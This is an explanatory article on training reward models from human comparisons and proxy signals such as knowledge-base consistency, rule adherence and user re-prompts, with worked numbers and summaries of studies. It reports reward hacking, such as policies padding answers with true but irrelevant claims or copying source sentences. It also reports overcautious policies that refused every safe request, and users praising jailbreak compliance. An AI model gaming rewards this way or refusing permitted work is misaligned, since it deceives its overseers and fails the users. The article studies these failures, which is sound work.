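# Reward models trained on human labels and automatic proxy signals

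## What is a reward model, and why train one on proxy signals?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be high when people would want that response. Chatbot developers use reward models in the later stages of training, when a language model can already write fluent text but still has to learn which responses are useful to the person asking. The reward model scores responses from the model being trained, called the policy, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards responses that score well. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

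Nobody can write a program that computes how good a summary is or how tactful a refusal is. People can usually tell, but they can't judge every response a policy writes during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the policy wrote two million responses in a training run. A reward model fitted to between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons scored those responses.

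Suppose a shop runs an assistant on its website, and a customer asks whether she can return an opened laptop after 20 days. Response A says no and offers a repair. Response B lists twelve true facts about the shop's policies but doesn't answer her question. Response C is a polite goodbye. Nearly anyone would pick A, but it is hard to turn that preference into a number.

### From human choices to a score

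Labellers see a prompt with two or more responses and choose the best. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for absolute scores, but people struggled to give fine-grained scores consistently. Their experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons are also noisy. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summaries.

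To turn choices into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring one item to another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of response a to prompt x is e raised to the power of a score r(x,a), then dividing top and bottom by that strength gives

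P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 0.90 and response B a score of 0.40. The difference is 0.50 and its sigmoid is 0.62, so the model predicts that 62% of labellers would choose A. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. If she chooses B, it is −log 0.38, or 0.97. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so a surprising label moves the scores more than an expected one.

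The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a 0.90 for the laptop question doesn't necessarily mean the same quality as a 0.90 for a poem. The label records that A beat B but not why, so the reward model has to find whatever features of the text predict such outcomes. Some developers have tried to get more information from each comparison. Meta's Llama 2 team, for example, added a margin to the loss based on the strength of the preference, but Meta dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

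In practice, the reward model is a language model. Engineers add a small linear layer that takes the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and outputs the score. According to Lambert, they usually train the model on a single pass through the data, because more passes risk overfitting.

### What developers do with the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Left alone, this process can carry the policy into text unlike anything the labellers saw, where the score means little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues used the reward

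R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets how much drift costs. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name KL penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has made twenty times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.1 × log 20, about 0.30, from its reward. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few stock responses. In the experiments on writing style it did a further job: labellers judged only the style, and the penalty was what kept the text coherent and on topic. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the resulting continuations to the starting model's 86% of the time, though Ziegler and colleagues warned that judges from the labelling pool can show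 only that a policy has fitted that pool.

A second use, called best-of-n, needs no training. The developer samples n responses, scores them and keeps the best. Best-of-n can also be used within a training loop. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, drew four candidates per prompt, updated the policy on the highest-scoring one, and also kept a KL penalty.

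A reward model's scores can also be used to choose training pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement-learning step. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt from the policy as it trained and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When they instead sampled four responses per prompt before training began, the average reached only 58.6, perhaps because the policy's writing changed during training and the stored responses no longer resembled it. Answer keys, checking programs and language-model judges scored the benchmarks, so the results do not directly measure what people thought of the responses.

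### Three proxy signals and their attraction

A proxy signal is a quantity that a developer computes automatically from text, rules, data or user behaviour and uses in place of a human judgement. Three matter most here. Knowledge-base consistency is how well a chosen set of documents, such as the shop's returns policy, supports the claims in a response. Rule adherence is how well a response follows written rules, as checked by ordinary code or by a grader, which is a model that judges whether a response meets a criterion. The third signal is whether the user sends a re-prompt, a message that repeats, rephrases or corrects an earlier request after the user has seen the response. The absence of a re-prompt counts in the response's favour.

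The plainest reason to use proxy signals is that they cost less than human labels. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of one human preference, as of 2026, at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of a judgement from a frontier AI model at less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large-scale effort to build preference data, reports paying much less for human labels, between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. Time may have been the tighter limit for that project, since fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, and a million would take more than six years at that rate. The final dataset had under 500,000 pairs that people had fully verified and tens of millions that an automatic procedure had curated. The paper credits the small verified part with most of the gain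 in performance, which is evidence against treating volume as a substitute for people.

User behaviour provides plenty of data without anyone asking for it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that a user has to stop to give a rating, while clicks and copies accumulate in the logs. Peng and colleagues extracted 186,000 labelled responses from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, without hiring anyone to compare responses. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, however, a language model classed about 82% as expressing no opinion of the previous response, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. A lack of feedback is generally hard to interpret because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a user may be satisfied with an answer and never copy it.

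Rules are also faster to update than labels. When a company revises its safety policy, last year's labels may still reflect the old one. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at OpenAI. Some annotators, ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, favoured the ones that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. Correcting that through labels means rewriting the instructions and collecting the data again. With rules, the researchers edit the text that the grader works from and refit a handful of weights. The refitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People still had to label 518 responses by hand so that the researchers could tune the grader's instructions.

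As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data, meaning judgements by AI models, has low noise and high bias. The same concern about bias applies to proxies in general. More data averages out noise but not bias, so a large amount of data from a proxy with a consistent error gives a developer a very precise estimate of slightly the wrong thing. Human data is only relatively low in bias. The summarising policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy.

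### Two places where a signal can enter

"Training on user feedback" can describe two different designs. In one, the feedback supplies the labels for training the reward model. Peng and colleagues, for example, had a language model read each user's follow-up message and assign the preceding response to one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They discarded the unclear middle level and trained a reward model to predict the other four from the conversation and the response. The follow-up messages then affect policy training only through the reward model's single score.

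In the other design, the developer leaves the reward model as it is and adds the signal beside its score while the policy trains. Mu and colleagues write the total reward for response c to prompt p as

R_total(p,c) = R_rm(p,c) + w₁φ₁(p,c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p,c).

R_rm is a reward model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness. Each φ is a number that a grader computes for the response, such as the probability that it contains an apology or judgemental language, and each w is a weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training similarly, with the set of reward signals and their relative weights shaping the model's behaviour.

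The choice has practical consequences. Mu and colleagues built a baseline from human safety labels, using annotators who knew the written policy well and rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. The first policy trained with the resulting reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. This happened because only a third of the labelled examples for safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model was trained on too few cases in which refusing was wrong. Safety examples made up just 1% of its training data, but they were enough to cause the failure. A rule added alongside the reward model's score avoids this failure because it penalises every needless refusal. It also gives the developer a weight to inspect and change, whereas in the labelling design the mix of examples in the dataset sets the balance between signals implicitly.

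Re-prompts are hard to use in the second design, because a re-prompt exists only after a real user has read a response, and no user reads most of what a policy writes in training. One solution is to train a predictor on past conversations and add its score. Han and colleagues did this with heart reactions instead of re-prompts. They gave the predictor a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts, however, so the weights seem to have divided the training effort between tasks rather than combined three scores for one response. The alternative is to train on live traffic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, describes converting users' responses to the deployed model into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

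### Scoring the laptop question

The shop in the invented example uses the second design. Each proxy gives a number between 0 and 1, and the shop adds these numbers up. The last proxy is the estimated chance that the customer will not have to ask again. The final columns include the score learned from human labels.

| Response | Knowledge-base consistency | Rule adherence | No re-prompt | Sum of proxies | Score from human labels | Total |
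|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: says no, offers a repair | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 3.15 |
| B: recites twelve policy facts | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 2.47 | 0.40 | 2.87 |
| C: says a polite goodbye | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

B scores highest on the proxies alone. Its facts match the shop's documents, and it breaks no rule, because no rule requires the assistant to answer the question. Even the goodbye does well on two of the three proxies, since it also breaks no rule and a customer who has just been dismissed seldom asks again. Each proxy measures what it is defined to measure, but maximising their sum can favour replies that don't answer the question, an example of Goodhart's law.

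All three uses of a score would pass the mistake on to the policy or the customer. Best-of-n would show the customer B. Reinforcement learning would make the policy more likely to produce B next time. A preference pair built from the highest and lowest sums would correctly train the policy to prefer B to C, but it would leave out A.

Adding the human-label score at equal weight puts A ahead of B again, 3.15 to 2.87. But what counts as equal weight depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Differences in a Bradley-Terry score are log-odds of a human choice, while knowledge-base consistency is a degree of support between 0 and 1, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale of their reward model by normalising it to mean 0 and variance 1, which is a convention. If the shop's engineers had chosen a scale one third as large, the human-label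 scores would rank the three responses the same way, but B's total would be higher than A's, 2.60 to 2.55.

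## What does it mean when a user asks again?

The shop's third proxy assumes that a customer who got what she needed won't ask again. Suppose the customer reads response A, which refuses the return and offers a repair, and writes "no, I mean the laptop is faulty". Response A was a poor answer for her, but she had never mentioned a fault. If she had instead written "and what about headphones?", the same response might have served her well. A developer who wants to train on such messages has to decide which ones count as re-prompts, and then how much to infer from each one about the response before it.

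Long before chatbots, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) showed in *Query Chains* that a search engine could learn a better ranking from a sequence of reformulated queries, which they called a query chain. People rarely look far down a page of results, so a single query gives evidence about only the top few, whereas a chain gives evidence about documents from the whole search session. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* reports that when human judges compared the top results of two queries in a chain and preferred one, they chose the later query's result 70% of the time and the earlier query's 30%. With voice assistants, someone who repeats a command may be correcting a misheard word rather than a bad answer.

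### Kinds of follow-up

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, drew up a taxonomy of user feedback to chatbots that later studies reuse. One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with 25 language models. After offensive and non-English conversations were dropped, 77 of the remaining 223 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. The examples below are invented for the laptop question.

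| Kind of message | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Can I send back a laptop I've opened?" | 37 |
| Correction with detail | "No, I bought it 20 days ago, not 30" | 18 |
| Correction without detail | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure? Even with the receipt?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Developers can use different kinds of follow-up messages in different ways. A detailed correction describes how to fix the response, while "that's wrong" justifies only a low rating. When a user rephrases a request, the developer can use the model's two responses as a preference pair, assuming the second was better than the first.

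Requests for clarification are hard to label. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count them as mildly negative, reasoning that the user expected something the response lacked. Peng and colleagues, who trained their reward model on WildChat, treat a related follow-up question as a sign of engagement and label the response positive. The message "can you elaborate more on 2", which *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes from students' ChatGPT logs, could plausibly be labelled negative under the first approach and positive under the second. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* separates such requests from repairs, where the student corrects a misreading, typically beginning with "no i meant".

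### Finding re-prompts in logs

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so researchers give a language model the definitions and ask it to find the matching messages. In the first attempt, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, which flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations. Of these, 58 were right, giving a precision of 43% (the share of flags that were correct) and a recall of 58% (the share of real cases that it found). Some of the errors are debatable. One user, told that the model was an AI trained on text, asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", and Mixtral classed this as a request for clarification. Despite the errors, the researchers ran the same procedure over the whole collection and got 173,859 examples, with about fifteen negative ones for every positive one.

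People don't fully agree on which of these messages are feedback either. Two annotators' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Their detector used a better prompt and a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and reached 61% precision but only 36% recall, so it missed nearly two thirds of the feedback.

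Three groups have measured how common feedback is in WildChat, and their results differ widely. Peng and colleagues classed about 18% of follow-up messages as feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort all user messages. They found that 26.5% were re-attempts with feedback, 4.8% were re-attempts without feedback and 1.25% were praise. The rest were opening requests (27.1%) and new requests (40.4%). Excluding opening requests, which can't be feedback, re-attempts with feedback and praise together make up about 38% of the remaining messages. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second user messages.

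The last sample is tiny, and the three groups drew their conversations differently, but I'd be surprised if sampling explained a range from 18% to 88%. The groups' definitions also differ greatly. Jin and colleagues' classification prompt includes the user's first request and the current one, but not the model's response. One user asked for 20 summer-camp themes, got them, and wrote "give me 20 more make them creative". Jin and colleagues count this as a re-attempt with feedback, but the user may have found the first 20 dull, or may have liked them and wanted more.

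After detection comes the label. Peng and colleagues number their four usable levels of satisfaction from 1 to 4 and train the reward model to estimate three probabilities: that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3).

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6, which is the expected level. Training doesn't require the levels to be equally spaced, but the sum spaces them equally, since moving from rejection to correction adds as much to the reward as moving from engagement to thanks.

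### How much one re-prompt proves

Even a perfect detector finds only the message, and the developer wants to know about the user's satisfaction. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose 40% of users are dissatisfied with a response, and that 60% of the dissatisfied users re-prompt but only 10% of the satisfied ones do. These numbers are invented. Then

P(dissatisfied | re-prompt) = (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80.

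Out of 100 users, 30 re-prompt, and 24 of those are dissatisfied, so a user who re-prompts is dissatisfied with probability 24/30, or 0.80. The other 70 stay silent, and 54 of them are satisfied, so a silent user is satisfied with probability 54/70, or 0.77. Silence is still much weaker evidence, because it raises the developer's estimate of satisfaction only from 0.60 to 0.77, while a re-prompt raises the estimate of dissatisfaction from 0.40 to 0.80. The silent group also includes 16 of the 40 dissatisfied users.

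What a re-prompt means also depends on how good the model already is. If only 10% of users are dissatisfied and both groups re-prompt at the same rates as before, 6 dissatisfied and 9 satisfied users re-prompt out of every 100, so the probability that a re-prompt comes from a dissatisfied user is 0.40. A developer who treats every re-prompt as a failure would then mostly penalise responses that satisfied users.

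Detection errors weaken the evidence further. Suppose, with the original numbers, that the detector has Mixtral's 43% precision and all its false alarms fall on users who didn't re-prompt. Then 43% of flagged users did re-prompt and are dissatisfied with probability 0.80, while the other 57% are dissatisfied with probability 0.23. Overall, a flagged user is dissatisfied with probability 0.47, hardly more than the 0.40 the developer started with.

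A satisfied user may re-prompt because she has a new request that resembles the old one, like the customer who moves on to headphones. Her first request may also have been vague, so the follow-up adds information missing from the first one. One WildChat user asked for "a 2000 word essay", received a long one, and then wrote "i said 2000 + word".

A third cause is that the model rightly declines a request and the user objects. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses, and no larger a share of those that drew negative feedback, so they can't account for most complaints. Complaints about justified refusals can still do a lot of damage in training. Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for them and found just 572 to fix, in a final dataset of 186,000. When they trained the smaller of their two reward models without this step, its accuracy on sensitive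 prompts, where refusing was the better response, fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. On harmless prompts, where answering was better, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The reward model had learned to prefer an answer almost regardless of the question. There are few other examples from which a reward model could learn when refusing is right.

A user who goes silent may have finished the job, given up, or missed the mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that a sample of 100 chatbot conversations from a 2019 dataset contained 48 annotated errors and only 11 pieces of feedback, so at least 37 errors drew no reaction. People may expect more of current models and complain more readily. Still, the ambiguity of silence let the shop's polite goodbye score 0.90 on the third proxy.

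### Training on re-attempts

Jin and colleagues at Meta tried to get around these problems by using the wording of the follow-up as well as the fact that the user sent one. In both of their methods, a language model first writes a persona from a user's past messages. The persona is a summary, in up to five points, of how that user likes to be answered.

The first method, User-Guided Rewrites, starts from a re-attempt with feedback. A language model revises the earlier response using the user's message, and the policy, with the persona in its prompt, is trained by DPO to prefer the revision to the original. The second, User-Based Rewards, works for requests that drew no reaction from the user. The policy writes 64 responses, an existing reward model called Athene scores them given the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a training pair.

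OpenAI's o3 compared each response with the one ChatGPT had originally given and picked the better one. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of these comparisons. It won 52.0% after training on user-guided rewrites and 51.3% after training on user-based rewards. But a control in which the model rewrote its responses from scratch, without seeing the user's follow-up, reached 46.3%. So about 14 of the 19.5 points gained with user-guided rewrites didn't require the follow-up. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the follow-up made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%).

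Filtering mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers dropped any rewrite that Athene scored below the original response, then filtered the remaining pairs by the rejected response's length and score and by the gap between the two scores. Filtering raised the gain on the o3 evaluation from 2.5 points to 23.4. Because the researchers used a conventional reward model to select which user feedback to keep, this looks to me more like a combined reward than like learning from users alone.

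Ten people each judged 50 responses, and together they preferred the two trained models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The reported comparison leaves out the rewrites made from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much the follow-ups contributed. The participants were also standing in for the WildChat users, who had reacted to ChatGPT's original replies. The researchers had replaced those replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's output.

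A separate experiment on mathematics used simulated users, who said which step of a solution was wrong but not how to fix it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is evidence that accurate feedback helps, but the simulated comments came from human annotations of each step, which are more reliable than comments from real users.

### The dispute over whether follow-ups help

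Liu and colleagues are the main sceptics. They had GPT-4o-mini improve responses that had drawn negative feedback, showing it either the original request alone or the request and the user's complaint. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new responses to conversations from LMSYS or WildChat, and had GPT-4 score the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, including the complaint raised the score in three of the four combinations of model and dataset and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered the score in all four. Mistral trained on WildChat scored 51.7 there without the complaints and 31.8 with them.

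The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. That seems plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

Praise was also a doubtful signal. Using an automatic toxicity scorer, Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the model for complying with requests it should have declined. In LMSYS, where many people come to test models, some of the praised conversations were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average, so what praise indicates depends partly on who is using the product.

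Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and the automatic judges are at fault. They took real complaints from open collections of conversations and kept the roughly 48% that would apply to anyone asking the same question. They excluded, for example, a user's later request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Two models then revised the criticised responses with and without seeing the complaint, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had addressed it.

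| Model revising the response | Issue resolved without the complaint | Issue resolved with the complaint | Judge right in decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

The decisive cases are those where only the revision made with the complaint resolved the issue. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked only which of the two revisions was better, should have picked that one every time, but for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions it did so in about a third of cases. If this is right, the usual way of testing user feedback is biased against it, and Liu and colleagues, who found little benefit in pairwise comparisons, could have missed a real benefit.

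I'm not convinced that the real-data results support such a strong conclusion. The check tests whether a revision addressed the complaint, and one of the two revisions was written with the complaint in its prompt. A model given an instruction will follow it more often than a model that wasn't, whether or not the user ends up better off. The check may also be unreliable. When people labelled 65 of the real cases by hand, the kappa was only 0.24, apparently for agreement between their labels and the automatic verdicts. Kappa can be low even with decent raw agreement if nearly all the verdicts are the same, but this is still weak support for the check, and the decisive cases depend on it too. If the check was wrong about which revision had solved the problem, some of the judge's "errors" were correct choices. Human comparisons of the revisions could have settled this, but the researchers found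 them too difficult to collect because the responses were long and the topics specialised.

Their controlled experiment is stronger. They planted a single error in good responses to difficult questions. For instance, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account, not just the inactive ones. Here the human labels gave a kappa of 0.81. Feedback raised the share of fixed errors by about 9 points for Gemini 3 Flash and more than 30 for Qwen3-8B. The judge chose the original response over its corrupted copy at least 96% of the time, but in the decisive cases from Gemini 3 Flash it picked the corrected revision only 55% of the time. So the judge could recognise the error when nothing else had changed, but often missed it when the two revisions also differed in style and arrangement.

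This makes me less confident in the kind of automatic comparison that Liu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both relied on, but it doesn't overturn the training results. In the 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual responses and didn't train any models, so we still don't know whether a policy trained on the complaints would serve its next user better. No one in this dispute asked the people who had complained which revision they preferred.

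### Using the content of the message

Two methods from 2026 use what the user wrote without first reducing it to good or bad. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model altogether. They compute the probability of each token in the old response twice, once from the conversation x up to that point and once with the user's next message o added as a hint. The training signal for token i is

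A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ].

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only". Given that reply as a hint, the model assigns much lower probability to the words after YES. If the comma's probability fell from 0.50 to 0.05, its signal would be log(0.05/0.50), about −2.3, and training would make the comma less likely next time. The signal therefore penalizes the part of the response that caused the complaint. A label for the whole response would also have penalized the correct YES.

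The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier work had selected because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the gains were only 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. These effects are small, and AlpacaEval depends on the kind of automatic judge that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend question in their 2026 study.

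This approach has the advantage of needing no separate detector for re-prompts. When a request for an email was followed by "What is 27*4?", the hint barely changed any token's probability, so the model learned almost nothing from the change of subject. But the approach doesn't protect against a user who praises harmful output, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't by itself distinguish benign feedback from an attempt to steer the model.

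*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes UNO, a system that tries to judge which user feedback to trust. UNO discards conversations with no follow-up and turns the complaints in the rest into written rules, such as "use a non-technical news style". It also has the model predict suitable rules from the request alone. If the predicted rules are close to those from the log, UNO treats the feedback as fairly safe and trains on it directly. If they are far apart, the user may have supplied something the model didn't know, or the feedback may be noise, and the researchers argue that the model can't tell which.

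However, the model has the least to learn from feedback it could nearly have predicted. In the experiment with planted errors, complaints were indispensable where the model had failed to find the fix by itself. As a compromise, UNO trains a separate critic on the more surprising feedback instead of training the answering model on it. The critic then suggests changes to a draft before the user sees it.

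## What does agreement with a knowledge base reward?

A developer can compute knowledge-base consistency for every response the policy writes in training because, unlike a re-prompt, it doesn't require a user. Checking facts by hand is expensive. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of $4 for one long response, and they did no human checking because of the cost.

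### From a response to a number

The usual procedure has four steps. A language model first splits the response into atomic claims, statements that each contain one piece of information. "Kiri Te Kanawa was born in 1944 in Gisborne, New Zealand" becomes one claim about the year and another about the place. A search engine then looks for passages relevant to each claim, and a language model decides whether they support it. Finally, a formula turns the verdicts into a score.

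If a response makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is P = S/T. A response whose only claim is supported has perfect precision, so researchers also measure how much a response covers. Some report S itself as the level of detail. Others choose a target number of claims K, define recall as R = min(1, S/K), and combine precision and recall as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). With 12 supported claims out of 24 and a target of 20, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.55.

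Two widely used tools are FActScore and VeriScore. FActScore was designed for biographies. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web for evidence. It originally took about two minutes per response, which was too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares VeriScore's verdicts with human judgement. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims independently, without seeing the verdicts. VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims they agreed on. They agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so a policy trained on these verdicts would lose credit for many true statements. Claim extraction is also unstable, as two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than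 half the time.

One way to handle unreliable verdicts is to give claims different weights. *FARCA* (2026) weights each claim's factual score by an estimate of its reliability, averages the weighted scores, and adds that average to separate rewards for a correct final answer and a valid format.

### Support, truth, relevance and usefulness

Suppose someone asks when a museum opens this Sunday. The knowledge base contains an old page that lists the opening time as 10 o'clock, but the museum now opens at 11.

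| Claim in the response | Supported by the source | True | Relevant | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opens at 10" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "It opens at 11" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The museum dates from 1887" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "It opens in the morning" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |

A knowledge-base score sees only the first of the four properties. The one claim the visitor needs is also the one that scores zero.

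Like the museum's page, any stored copy of a source is out of date to some degree. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks claims against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025, so the copy would contain no support for a correct statement about a later event.

Missing entries probably matter more. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against web search, then rechecked them using only the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for every method that wrote long answers, because the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The ranking of the methods also changed. Since most scoring formulas treat "no evidence found" like "false", a policy can score higher by stating well-documented facts instead of obscure ones that may be equally true.

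If an entry is wrong, the reward can favour repeating the error. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) train a reward model for systems that answer from retrieved documents. They instruct the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, that a response should follow the documents even where these contradict what the model learned in training. That is sensible for a question about a shop's returns policy, where the document more or less settles the truth, but riskier when a medical question is answered from a random web page. People agreed with o3-mini's choices on 81% of 300 pairs, but they were applying the same criteria, so the figure doesn't show whether readers would want a response to follow the source when it's wrong.

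Agreement with a knowledge base can also reward irrelevant statements. The sentence about Kiri Te Kanawa comes from a response that Amatya and colleagues collected when they asked a model for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa. The model had little information about Rangi and wrote about the famous soprano instead, and the response scored 0.67 for factuality.

### Why true padding pays

Chen and colleagues set out to stop a policy from raising its precision by saying less. They trained a model that reasons before it answers, using the reward

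R = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, J is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the response to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this term relevance, though the judge also considers general quality. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

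The 1 added to the denominator makes the first term higher for responses with more claims, even when precision is the same. A response with three claims, all supported, scores 3/4 = 0.75 on this term, while one with twelve, all supported, scores 12/13 = 0.92. If the last nine claims are true but irrelevant, they still raise the score by 0.17.

Padding can raise the expected score even if some of the added claims are false. If a response has T claims and S of them are supported, adding a claim that has probability p of being supported changes the expected first term from S/(1 + T) to (S + p)/(2 + T). This is an increase whenever p is greater than the current score, S/(1 + T), so padding helps most on the questions the policy answers worst. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, an untrained model's biographies averaged about 28 claims, 12 of them supported, which gives a score of roughly 0.42. General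 facts about the subject's profession are much more likely than that to be supported.

Chen and colleagues saw this in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward switched on. The results below are averages over six benchmarks. VeriScore counted the claims, and GPT-4o chose between each trained model's responses and the starting model's.

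| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
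| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision and the second-highest level of detail had the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had inflated both numbers with general statements that were correct but less relevant. Precision alone also produced more supported claims than the starting model, as one would expect from the added 1. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%.

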